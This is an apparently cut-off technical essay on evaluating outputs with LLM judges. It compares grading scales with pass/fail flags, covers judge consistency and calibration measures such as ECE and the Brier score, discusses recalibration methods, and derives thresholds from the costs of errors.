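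Suppose a rater scores answers from 0 to 100, and each score is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 points. If two answers deserve 71 and 74, the rater will put them in the wrong order about 42% of the time, so a scale fine enough to separate them adds little. If they deserve 55 and 95, that error rate falls to about 0.2%. A scale with steps of 10 would keep nearly all the useful information, while a pass mark of 50 would usually record both the 55 and the 95 as passes.

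The pass mark does not remove the noise either. The answer that deserves 55 will fall below 50 about 31% of the time, and two such raters would disagree 43% of the time about whether it passes. Replacing five grades with two reduces the number of boundaries where raters can be inconsistent from four to one. But a slip across that one boundary turns a pass into a fail, whereas a slip from 3 to 4 on the five-grade scale moves the score by one grade.

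Simple agreement rates can hide this, because raters agree more often by chance when they have fewer options. Two raters who guess at random agree half the time on a yes/no question and a fifth of the time on a five-grade scale. The effect is stronger when one answer dominates. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives the example of a label that applies 95% of the time. Two raters who assigned it at that rate without reading anything would agree on 90.5% of items, so 90% agreement would be worse than chance. A fair comparison between scales has to correct for chance agreement.

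### Experiments with grading scales

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested how the grading scale affects agreement between people and LLM judges. They took 25 items from each of six benchmarks and had 12 graduate students and six language models score all 150 items once on each of three scales, 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The students used the scales in random order.

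The team measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It treats each score as the sum of an overall average, an effect of the item, an effect of the rater and random error. For a single rater, the ICC estimates

variance between items ÷ (variance between items + variance between raters + error variance).

An ICC of 1 means perfect agreement. Unlike an ordinary correlation, the ICC falls if one rater always scores two points higher than another. The table shows the agreement between the average human score and the average model score.

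| Task | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Toxicity | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral choices | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Quality of summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Quality of chatbot conversations | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
| All six together | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |

The 0 to 5 scale produced the highest agreement overall and on four of the six tasks. But the task affected agreement far more than the scale did. With only 25 items per task, some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. Agreement did not rise steadily as the range shrank, since the 0 to 100 scale had higher agreement overall than the 0 to 10 scale.

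We can infer little about pass/fail from these results, because Li and colleagues did not test it. They also allowed fractions on every scale, such as 3.7 out of 5, so the experiment compared scales with different ranges rather than different numbers of grades. Li and colleagues cite earlier research that directly compared finer scales with coarse or binary ones for human ratings of machine-written text. The finer scales tended to produce more consistent ratings. That contradicts Instacart's experience, although Instacart's raters were mostly LLMs.

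#### How much clearer a yes/no question has to be

The study's figures do support Husain's complaint about individual raters. On summaries scored from 0 to 5, the 12 students' average scores had a reliability of 0.930, but the ICC formulas imply a reliability of only about 0.53 for one student. A company with one rater would not have the benefit of averaging.

Converting one rater's grades into flags would make them less reliable still. If two raters' grades follow a normal distribution and correlate at *r*, and the threshold is in the middle, their flags correlate at

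(2 ÷ π) × arcsin(*r*).

If the underlying judgements correlate at *r* = 0.53, the flags correlate at about 0.35. This assumes that raters judge as before but report only which side of the threshold their judgement falls on. Supporters of pass/fail expect a yes/no question to produce a better judgement. For the flags to correlate at 0.53, the underlying judgements would have to correlate at about 0.73, which would mean removing around 60% of the noise variance.

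A well-chosen yes-or-no question could make raters more consistent. Raters who disagree about how good a summary is may agree completely about whether it names the wrong person. But "Is this summary good?" gives them no more guidance than a request for a grade, so it is unlikely to make them much more consistent.

Grades can have written criteria too. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had 48 experts grade mathematical proofs written by language models as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1. The criteria clearly distinguish a 0.9, for a proof with a small oversight such as a missing edge case, from a 0.75, for a proof with an actual error that does not spread to the rest of the argument. The team also adapted the criteria to each problem, and the grading took more than 1,000 hours. Few companies could put that much work into grading a chatbot.

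### Judges that contradict themselves

LLM judges often change their verdicts when they see the same material again. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open-weight models as judges three times each, with identical prompts and settings. They measured each model's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Researchers commonly treat 0.8 as good.

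| Judge | Is the summary consistent with its source? (yes/no) | Which conversation is better? (A, B or tie) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.326 | 0.265 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.628 | 0.507 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.788 | 0.563 |

None of the judges reached 0.8 on either task, even though one task had only two possible answers. On the second task, the most reliable judge gave the same answer in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases. When the judges graded summaries from 1 to 5, two were highly consistent on coherence and factual consistency, but all three were unreliable on fluency. The tasks used different material, so the results cannot isolate the effect of the number of options, but they show that a yes/no format does not guarantee a stable verdict. Newer judges may be steadier, since the models tested are well behind the current frontier.

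An evaluator can make a judge more repeatable by turning off random sampling. When Haldar and Hockenmaier did this on the yes/no task, the judges' balanced accuracy against human labels was slightly lower than in an average single run. Qwen's fell from 79.4% to 79.2%, while taking the majority verdict of three runs raised it to 80.6%. By recording all three verdicts, an evaluator could also identify the cases that split two to one, which are probably closer to the threshold.

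*TrustJudge* (2025) documents judges that give one response a lower score than another but prefer it when they compare the two directly. This supports the suspicion that small differences between grades may mean little. Judges can also be inconsistent across direct comparisons, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### Strict verdicts from lenient judges

If vague grades were the main cause of bad judgements, asking for a strict verdict should help. Gonzalez and colleagues tested this on LLM judges. Their benchmark contains 272 university-level problems and more than 1,300 proofs by five language models. Seven LLM judges graded the proofs on the same scale as the human experts, and a score of 0.9 or more counted as a pass.

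The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. The table shows, for three of the judges, the share of flawed proofs (those the experts failed) that each one passed.

| Judge | Pass rate | Flawed proofs passed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% |

DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the experts' pass rate partly because it rejected 12.3% of the proofs the experts had passed, which offset some of its leniency.

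To test whether the six-value scale was confusing the judges, the researchers told the judges to return only pass or fail, using the same standard. The leniency persisted, and judges such as Llama 4 Maverick still accepted many proofs that the experts had rejected. Gonzalez and colleagues do not publish figures for this run, so the change may have brought a modest improvement. But the result suggests that the judges' main problem was their standard for a good proof, which the new answer format did not correct.

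The team also let judges write a critique before or after the decision. The judges often identified serious flaws in a proof and then passed it anyway. Husain's argument that critiques clarify a rater's expectations may hold for human experts, but an LLM judge's verdict may not match its own critique.

The grades also contained information that the pass rate left out. In mathematical analysis, the models' average scores reached about 0.88 while their pass rates were lower, because many proofs had one subtle error and scored 0.75. A pass/fail record would give those proofs the same mark as nonsense.

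### Splitting one judgement into many questions

Husain and Shankar suggest that teams that want to track gradual improvement use several yes-or-no checks. For example, a team can list five facts that a reply should include and check for each one separately, instead of grading factual accuracy from 1 to 5. A reply with four of the facts scores 4 out of 5, so the team still gets a grade even though the raters only answer yes or no.

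In *Ask, Don't Judge*, Cho, Chawla and colleagues (2026) automated this approach in a system called BinEval. NotesByLex's *Decomposing LLM Judge Scores Into Yes/No Questions* describes how it works. A language model turns the task's instructions into a list of requirements, breaks each requirement into yes/no questions, and groups the questions under properties such as coherence or relevance. An LLM judge then answers each question independently. The score for a property is the share of its questions answered yes, so every question has equal weight. Faithfulness scores combine the verdicts on separate claims in the same way.

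Suppose a travel company uses five questions to check replies to customers whose flights were cancelled. Here are the results for three replies:

| Question | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it say whether the customer can get a refund? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the refund amount correct? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does it give the deadline for claiming? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does it link to the claim form? | Yes | Yes | No |
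| Is it under 100 words? | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Score with equal weights** | **0.8** | **0.8** | **0.6** |

A and B have the same score, although A is only too long and B gives the customer the wrong amount. Weighting the questions equally treats them as equally important and lets a yes on one make up for a no on any other. If the company counted the refund amount six times as heavily as each of the other questions, A, B and C would score 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, which would put C ahead of B.

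With equal weights, a topic also counts for more if more questions cover it. If the company split the question about the link into "Is there a link?" and "Does the link work?", links would make up a third of the score instead of a fifth. The same mistake can count twice if two questions are related. Wu reports that LLM judges struggled to separate similar criteria and sometimes failed a conversation on several of them when it violated only one.

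Anyone who chooses other weights has to defend them, and Husain and Shankar discourage complicated weighted scores. They prefer to report the share of replies that pass every check, or to report separate pass rates for problems serious enough to block a release and problems the company can tolerate. In the example, a wrong refund amount could count as serious and a reply over the word limit as tolerable. B would then fail the serious check, while A would fail only the tolerable one.

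But a rule that requires a pass on every check is sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If the judge gets each of the five answers wrong 10% of the time, independently, it will get all five right only 59% of the time, so a perfect reply would fail 41% of the time. Its score would average 0.9. Averaging tolerates occasional mistakes better as long as they are independent, but a judge that has misread the refund policy may get several answers wrong at once.

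#### Does splitting improve the judgement?

NotesByLex reports that BinEval had the best average correlation with human ratings on two benchmarks, one for summaries and one for dialogue. Its average rank correlation on the summaries was 0.563. An earlier system asked a single yes/no question about each property, and its verdicts on fluency had almost no correlation with the human ratings. BinEval's scores were also distributed much like people's, whereas other LLM judges gave most summaries high marks. The concern that raters will favor the middle of a scale may therefore be less relevant to LLM judges, which tend to give high scores.

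BinEval did worst on relevance, where a system that asked for a grade did better. Relevance was also the only property that did not improve when the researchers used the failed questions to rewrite the judge's prompt. Whether a summary covers what matters in an article depends on the whole article and is hard to reduce to separate checks. The best BinEval results came from a Claude model and the best results for the grading system came from GPT-4, so some of the differences may come from the models rather than the questions.

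*SESSE* (2026) tried a similar approach on pairs of responses. For each sub-question, the judge picks response A, response B or "not applicable". With capable judges, accuracy did not differ significantly from asking which response was better overall. The sub-questions did show where a response had failed, but the method needed about 282 model calls per example. It did worse on code and reasoning, where sub-questions cannot establish whether a program runs or a derivation is correct. The extra calls would be hard to justify for a company that only needs to know which response is better.

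### Well-posed questions and discarded scores

"Does the reply link to the claim form?" is a well-posed yes/no question, because two people who look at the reply will give the same answer and that answer has no degrees. Recording only the yes or no loses no information about whether the link is there.

To answer "Is the reply concise?", by contrast, a rater judges how concise the reply is and applies a private cutoff, but the flag records only whether it passed. Instacart still asks this kind of question, but Wu says the team uses the answers only to spot large or unexpected changes. An evaluator who needs more detail could look for concrete questions to ask instead, use several raters, or allow an answer such as "maybe".

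In a third case, a judge gives a reply 0.71 for relevance, and the software records a pass and discards the score. Husain and Shankar's arguments do not support discarding it, because they object to asking raters for grades they cannot assign consistently, and here the judge has already produced the grade. If 0.71 is unreliable, so is the pass derived from it. A team worried that colleagues will read too much into small changes can show the pass rate on its dashboard and keep the scores in the log, where an engineer can still see that this reply only just passed.

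## What happens to calibration when a score becomes a flag

If a judge's scores are well-calibrated probabilities, we can calculate exactly how much predictive accuracy an evaluator loses by keeping only the flags, and how much of that loss the evaluator can recover later.

### Measuring calibration

Let *p* be the score a judge gives an output, and let *y* be 1 if the output has the property and 0 if it does not. The formal condition for calibration, given in *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023), is that for every value of *p*,

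P(*y* = 1 | score = *p*) = *p*.

When raters reasonably disagree about the label, an evaluator can instead compare *p* with the share of raters who would apply it. Calibration also lets an evaluator set a threshold that minimises the expected loss from errors, according to the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021).

To check calibration, evaluators take a sample of outputs with known labels and draw a reliability diagram. They sort the outputs into bins by score, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and plot one point per bin. The horizontal axis shows the bin's average score, and the vertical axis shows the share of its outputs that have the property. If the judge is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. If only 70% of the outputs scored around 0.9 have the property, that bin's point falls well below the diagonal.

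Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average vertical distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ (outputs in bin ÷ all outputs) × |share with the property − average score|.

Suppose 600 answers have an average hallucination score of 0.10 and 15% of them are hallucinated, while another 400 have an average score of 0.90 and 70% are hallucinated. With these two bins, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.11. Studies of LLM judges often apply the same formula to the judge's confidence in its verdicts and the share of verdicts that are right.

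Measured calibration depends on the choice of bins, because errors in opposite directions cancel if they fall in the same bin. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) criticise traditional reliability diagrams for changing with such arbitrary choices and propose a method that selects the bins automatically.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the score and the truth:

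Brier = average of (*p* − *y*)².

Lower Brier scores are better. A perfect judge scores 0, and one that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. The Brier score is strictly proper, so a judge gets the best expected result only by reporting the true probability. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) uses it for this reason to compare ways of combining LLM judges. The score can also be read as the average loss from errors over all possible thresholds.

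### Calibration and ranking

A judge can be calibrated without helping anyone find the bad answers. If 20% of a chatbot's answers are hallucinated, a judge that gives every answer a 0.2 probability of being hallucinated is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish the hallucinated answers from the sound ones. Another judge might give every hallucinated answer 0.3 and every sound one 0.2. Its scores are poorly calibrated, but they rank every hallucinated answer above every sound one.

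The usual measure of ranking is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen output with the property scores higher than a randomly chosen output without it, counting ties as half. The first judge has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing, and the second has an AUROC of 1.

The Brier score reflects both abilities. If *r* is the share of outputs scored *p* that have the property, then

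Brier = average of (*p* − *r*)² + average of *r*(1 − *r*).

The first term is calibration error, and the second is refinement, which is small when the scores separate outputs with the property from those without it. The judge that always gives 0.2 has a calibration error of 0 and a refinement term of 0.16. The judge that gives 0.3 or 0.2 has a calibration error of 0.13 and a refinement term of 0.

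Calibration is easy to confuse with the ability to separate relevant documents from irrelevant ones. A judge that gives 0.7 to a set of documents is calibrated if 70% of them are relevant. *PRECISE* (2026), which uses LLM judges to evaluate search results, describes an ideally calibrated system as one that scores relevant documents close to 1 and irrelevant ones close to 0. That standard requires almost perfect separation, so the judge that gives 0.7 would fail it despite being calibrated.

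### What the flag costs

Suppose the calibrated probability for an output is *p*, but someone predicts *q* instead. The output has the property with probability *p*, which makes the squared error (1 − *q*)². Otherwise the squared error is *q*². The expected error is therefore

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The first term on the right remains even if *q* equals *p*, because the outcome is uncertain. The second term is the extra error when *q* differs from *p*.

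Someone who has only flags must use the same *q* for every flagged output. The best choice is the average probability of those outputs, *m*. The extra error is then the average of (*p* − *m*)², which is the variance of their probabilities. Any other choice of *q* adds (*m* − *q*)² to that error.

For example, suppose a judge flags a set of answers as hallucinated, half of them with a probability of 0.55 and half with 0.95.

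| What the reader uses | Predictions | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The scores | 0.55 and 0.95 | 0.1475 |
| The group's average | 0.75 for every answer | 0.1875 |
| The flag, taken as certain | 1 for every answer | 0.25 |

Each probability is 0.2 away from the average of 0.75, so the variance is 0.04, which is the difference between the first two rows. Treating the flag as certain adds (0.75 − 1)², or 0.0625.

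An evaluator can repair the larger loss by labelling a sample of the flagged answers, finding that about 75% are hallucinated, and from then on treating each flag as a 0.75 probability of hallucination. The flags would then be perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. But the loss of 0.04 would remain, because it is a loss of refinement, which ECE does not measure. An evaluator who checked only ECE would conclude that flags were as good as scores.

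The permanent loss depends on how spread out the probabilities are. If a judge's scores for flagged answers are spread evenly between 0.90 and 1, the variance is less than 0.001, and the flag loses almost nothing. If calibrated scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.5, the expected Brier score is 0.167 using the scores and 0.1875 using the average score on each side of the threshold. Answering 0.5 every time would give 0.25, so the flags keep three quarters of the scores' improvement. But if the reader treats the flags as certain, the Brier score is 0.25 again, even though three quarters of the verdicts are right.

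Probabilities as far apart as 0.55 and 0.95 occur in practice. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested JEV, a commercial judge that returns a probability for each permitted answer and no text. They took the probability of its chosen answer as its confidence. JEV was right on 55.1% of the 214 items where its confidence was below 0.6, and on 97.8% of the 2,332 items where it was 1. A log that recorded only the verdicts would not distinguish between these groups.

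The researchers used this difference by accepting JEV's verdict when its confidence was at least 0.9 and otherwise using GPT-6 Astra, a much more expensive judge. The combination picked the better response in 93.4% of 1,610 pairs, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 Astra alone, and cost 41% as much. If they had only had JEV's verdicts, without its confidence scores, they could not have chosen which pairs to send to GPT-6 Astra.

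### The cut inside an LLM judge

Some evaluators discard a judge's probabilities without realising that it produced any. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). So when a model acting as judge grades a reply from 1 to 9, it assigns a probability to every grade, but the software usually records only the most likely one, the mode. The alternative is to record the mean, which weights each grade by its probability.

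| Reply | Probabilities of the grades | Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 (40%), 8 (30%), 9 (30%) | 7 | 7.9 |
| B | 7 (40%), 6 (35%), 5 (25%) | 7 | 6.15 |

Replies A and B both get a 7 in the log, although the judge's distribution of grades skews higher for A and lower for B. With a pass mark of 7, both replies pass if the flag is based on the mode, but B fails if it is based on the mean.

The same thing happens with yes/no questions, where taking the most likely answer amounts to applying a threshold of 0.5 to an unrecorded probability.

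*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the mean and the mode on pairs of responses for which people had chosen the better one. The comparison used four judge models and two benchmarks, RewardBench and MT-Bench, and gave half credit for a tie. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. The table shows results on RewardBench for two judges that graded each response separately, on a scale of 1 to 9, without explaining the grade first.

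| Judge | Accuracy with mode | Accuracy with mean | Brier score with mode | Brier score with mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 0.118 | 0.102 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 0.192 | 0.155 |

Most of the difference in accuracy came from ties. GPT-4o's most likely grade was the same for both responses in 17% of pairs, and Llama's in 35%. In those tied pairs, the mean grade was still higher for the better response 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama. On a finer scale of 99 grades, GPT-4o's most likely grade tied slightly more often, in 20% of pairs, while the mean rounded to a whole grade tied in only 3%.

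Wang and colleagues also found that asking the judge to explain its reasoning first concentrated its grade distribution more tightly around one grade. With grades rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's distribution fell from 0.103 to 0.039. Leaving out the explanation raised the four judges' accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 6.5 points when the score was the mean of the distribution and 1.4 points when it was the mode.

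These judges are far behind the current frontier. Many newer ones reason at length before answering, which limits how much an evaluator can learn from token probabilities. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes an attempt to use these probabilities to find out whether judges had seriously considered a "conflicting evidence" verdict. This failed because the judges had already reached a verdict in their written reasoning, and the final token only copied it. A probability near 1 for that token therefore does not show that the judge was confident before it began reasoning. An evaluator can instead ask such a judge to state a probability, or run it several times and record how often it gives each verdict.

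### How well calibrated judges are

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models that label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, using 12 benchmarks. It measured expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between a model's confidence in its labels and the share of those labels that were correct. On the ordinary benchmarks, the lowest average ECE was 14.4% for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for responses (MD-Judge). The models tended to be overconfident, with many predictions above 90% confidence. ECE also varied widely between benchmarks, and WildGuard's was 4.4% on one set of prompts and 33.8% on another.

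Some figures measured in 2026 are much lower, though for different tasks. Li and colleagues asked 15 LLM judges, including JEV, to give a verdict and a probability for each permitted answer. The judges chose the better of two responses on RewardBench and on JudgeBench, which has harder questions in areas such as mathematics and code. On HaluEval, they decided whether the supplied evidence supported an answer. The table gives the ECE of five judges on each benchmark, and their AUROC for separating right verdicts from wrong ones on HaluEval.

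| Judge | RewardBench ECE | JudgeBench ECE | HaluEval ECE | HaluEval AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.83 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.47 |

On HaluEval, JEV and GPT-4.1 mini have the same expected calibration error (ECE), but only JEV's confidence helps identify its mistakes. GPT-4.1 mini's confidence is slightly worse than random guessing at identifying which of its verdicts are wrong.

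Some of the apparent miscalibration on HaluEval came from wrong labels. The researchers had people check disputed answers in a subset of 240 and replaced 28 labels. The judges' probabilities stayed the same, but GPT-6 Astra's ECE on the subset fell from 0.123 to 0.010 and JEV's from 0.070 to 0.017, so Astra went from being worse calibrated than JEV to better. Both judges may be less well calibrated than the corrected figures suggest, because people mostly checked answers on which at least one judge had disagreed with the label. They would usually have missed wrong labels that both judges agreed with.

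Calibration was much worse when the judges had no evidence to consult. On 200 general chatbot responses, GPT-5.4 agreed with human hallucination labels 56.0% of the time, though its average confidence was 0.96. Its AUROC was 0.51, so its confidence had almost no relation to whether it was right. JEV and GPT-4.1 mini did no better. Keeping the confidence scores here would add almost no information to the flags.

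Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, measured calibration on yes/no criteria for chemistry answers and health advice. JEV's expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.056 and 0.096. Perplexity's Decider, a similar model, had an ECE of 0.084 on the chemistry answers but 0.148 on the health advice, where it was overconfident in both "yes" and "no" verdicts. An evaluator cannot assume that a judge calibrated on one task will be calibrated on another.

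### Recalibrating scores that are not probabilities

The Brier calculation assumes calibrated probabilities, and these results support the objection that raw judge scores often are not calibrated. *VERA* (2026), a method for estimating when to trust a judge, notes that the probability a model assigns to its verdict need not match the chance that the verdict is right. Liu and colleagues left commercial moderation services out of their study because the services' scores could not simply be interpreted as probabilities.

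The objection is a good reason not to read a raw 0.9 as a 90% chance, but the score is still worth keeping because an evaluator with labelled outputs can learn what a 0.9 from that judge usually means. The general procedure is to fit a conversion from scores to probabilities on one set of labelled outputs and test it on another. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), a study of kidney disease prediction, kept its test data out of the fitting so that the conversion could be tested on separate data.

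#### Three methods

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve. *Probability Calibration for Knowledge Graph Embedding Models* (2019) gives the formula as

new probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*as* + *b*)),

where *s* is the raw score. The evaluator chooses *a* and *b* to make the known labels as likely as possible, which is an ordinary logistic regression, and then applies the formula to new scores. If the fit gives *a* = 4 and *b* = −3, a raw score of 0.9 becomes 0.65 and a raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.27. Because *s* can be any number, the method also works for grades from 1 to 5.

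Temperature scaling divides a language model's logits, the raw values it computes for each possible label, by a single parameter *T* before they are converted to probabilities. Probabilities become less extreme when *T* is above 1 and more extreme when it is below 1. With two labels and *T* = 2, the new odds are the square root of the old ones. A probability of 0.98 has odds of 49 to 1, which become 7 to 1, or 0.875. A probability of 0.5 stays the same, so no verdict changes. The method can correct general overconfidence but not a bias towards one of the two labels.

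Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. The evaluator sorts the labelled outputs from lowest to highest score and treats each label, 0 or 1, as its own block. Wherever a block has a higher average than the next one, the evaluator merges the two and uses their combined average, repeating this until the averages no longer fall. Suppose five sorted outputs have the labels 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The second label is higher than the third, so they merge, and the fitted probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. Five labels are far too few in practice, as the implausible probabilities of 0 and 1 show, but with enough data the method can fit curves that Platt scaling cannot. Dimitriadis and colleagues use the same merging procedure to choose the bins in their reliability diagrams.

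#### Why recalibration cannot undo a flag

Each of these methods computes a probability from the recorded value alone, so two outputs with the same recorded value get the same probability. When the scores are available, Platt scaling with a positive *a* and temperature scaling preserve the order of the outputs, and isotonic regression does too, except where it creates ties. But a log of flags contains only two values, so these methods can produce at most two probabilities from it.

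In the earlier example, Platt scaling or isotonic regression could convert every flag to 0.75 and reduce the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.1875. Neither could reach 0.1475, because the answers that scored 0.55 and 0.95 now have the same flag. Temperature scaling would not help, because a probability of 1 has infinite odds and stays at 1 whatever the value of *T*. The evaluator would have to judge the texts again to separate the answers.

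#### How well recalibration works

Recalibration can also make scores worse, particularly with few labels. Li and colleagues tried temperature scaling on JEV and measured negative log-likelihood, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Lower values are better. On HaluEval, a fit to 32 judgements lowered it from 0.496 to 0.304 on new data. On JudgeBench, a fit to 32 pairs raised it from 0.449 to 0.475, and on RewardBench, a fit to 64 pairs raised it from 0.192 to 0.216. Liu and colleagues fitted a temperature for each moderation model on one benchmark and used it on the others. The average ECE for responses fell from 22.7% to 19.4% for Llama Guard but rose from 11.4% to 14.5% for MD-Judge. An evaluator who has kept the raw scores can discard a bad fit and try again with more labels.

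A second LLM judge would be a cheap but risky source of those labels. Rao and Callison-Burch found that other LLM judges repeated JEV's most confident errors on graded criteria 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50.3% if the errors were independent. If an evaluator used those judges' verdicts as labels, these errors would mostly count as correct.

Scores can also be calibrated on average but wrong for particular groups. A judge might be overconfident in long answers, or in answers from its own family of models, and underconfident in others. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats such biases as calibration errors within groups and adjusts the judge's scores to reduce them in many groups at once. On benchmarks of human preferences, this reduced the errors and improved the judge's predictions. Such an adjustment might reverse a 0.55 preference for a long answer but leave a 0.95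 preference in place. An evaluator with only the verdicts could find that long answers won too often, but couldn't tell which of those wins were close.

Flags from several judges retain some of this detail if the evaluator stores them separately. Three judges who each answer pass or fail can produce eight patterns of verdicts, and an evaluator with enough human labels can estimate how often outputs with each pattern have the property. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) studies this approach and its main drawback, which is that each added judge creates more patterns to estimate from the same labels.

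## Choosing the threshold

If a judge's scores are calibrated, whether to flag an answer with a hallucination score of 0.3 depends on how harmful it would be to flag it wrongly compared with passing it wrongly.

### A threshold from the costs of errors

Suppose a hospital's chatbot answers nurses' questions, and a pharmacist checks every flagged answer before a nurse sees it. A false alarm (a false positive) costs the hospital *F*, and a miss (a false negative) costs it *M*. If an answer is hallucinated with probability *p*, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, because the flag is a mistake only if the answer is sound. Letting it through has an expected cost of *pM*. Flagging is cheaper when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to

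*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

If a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 0.1. The unit of harm in the table is one false alarm.

| Probability of hallucination | Expected cost of flagging | Expected cost of not flagging |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 2.70 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 5.40 |

The hospital should flag the answer that scores 0.3, even though it is probably sound. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a similar example from banking, where it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the loss from a wrong flag to the loss from a wrong pass, so doubling both losses doesn't change it.

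*F* and *M* are the extra costs of a mistake compared with the right decision. If each check by the pharmacist costs $5 and each hallucination that reaches a nurse costs $50, a false alarm wastes $5. A miss costs $50 but saves the $5 check, so its extra cost is $45, nine times that of a false alarm. The threshold is again 0.1, which is also $5 ÷ $50.

### What a threshold of 0.5 assumes

The formula gives 0.5 only when the two mistakes are equally bad. DeepEval and garak both default to 0.5, and Elkan points out that standard learning algorithms use it implicitly, because they are designed to maximize accuracy, which counts every mistake equally. An evaluator who keeps the default has therefore assumed, perhaps without noticing, that the two mistakes are equally bad.

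*SENTRA* (2025) presents a detector of machine-written text and calls its test threshold of 0.50 arbitrary. In deployment, it instead tunes the threshold to a chosen false positive rate on web pages from before the release of GPT-2. People wrote nearly all of those pages, so almost any flag on them is a false positive.

Users who weigh mistakes differently need different flags. Suppose a judge gives 1,000 answers calibrated scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, so half the answers are hallucinated. The hospital considers one missed hallucination as bad as nine false alarms, while an advertising agency that uses the same chatbot for brainstorming considers the two mistakes equally bad.

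| Rule | False alarms | Misses | Cost to the hospital | Cost to the agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag above 0.1 | 405 | 5 | 450 | 410 |
| Flag above 0.5 | 125 | 125 | 1,250 | 250 |
| Flag everything | 500 | 0 | 500 | 500 |

If the hospital received only flags set at a threshold of 0.5, it would do better to ignore them and check every answer. With the scores, both customers could apply their own thresholds. Weather forecasters face the same problem, and Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* uses a similar cost model to study how the benefit of a forecast varies between users.

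#### Costs that vary from one output to the next

One user may also need several thresholds. In Elkan's card example, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. It loses the full amount if it approves a fraudulent payment, and earns 2% of the amount if it approves a legitimate one. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment if the chance of fraud is above 40%, but a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. The hospital could likewise set a lower threshold for answers about doses than for answers about visiting hours.

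Few evaluators can put a price on each mistake. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, estimate the relative cost of a mistake from annotators' votes, as the size of

log((yes votes + 1) ÷ (no votes + 1)).

With ten annotators, a mistake on a unanimous comment counts about seven times as much as one on a comment that split them six to four. On the Civil Comments data, a simple toxicity classifier got 5.3% of comments wrong but incurred only 1.8% of the maximum possible penalty, because most of its mistakes were on comments that had divided the annotators. An error rate calculated from flags alone would not show this. However, votes measure how clear a case is, which may differ from how harmful it is. Misclassifying a veiled threat that half the annotators overlooked would carry only a small penalty.

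### When the costs are uncertain

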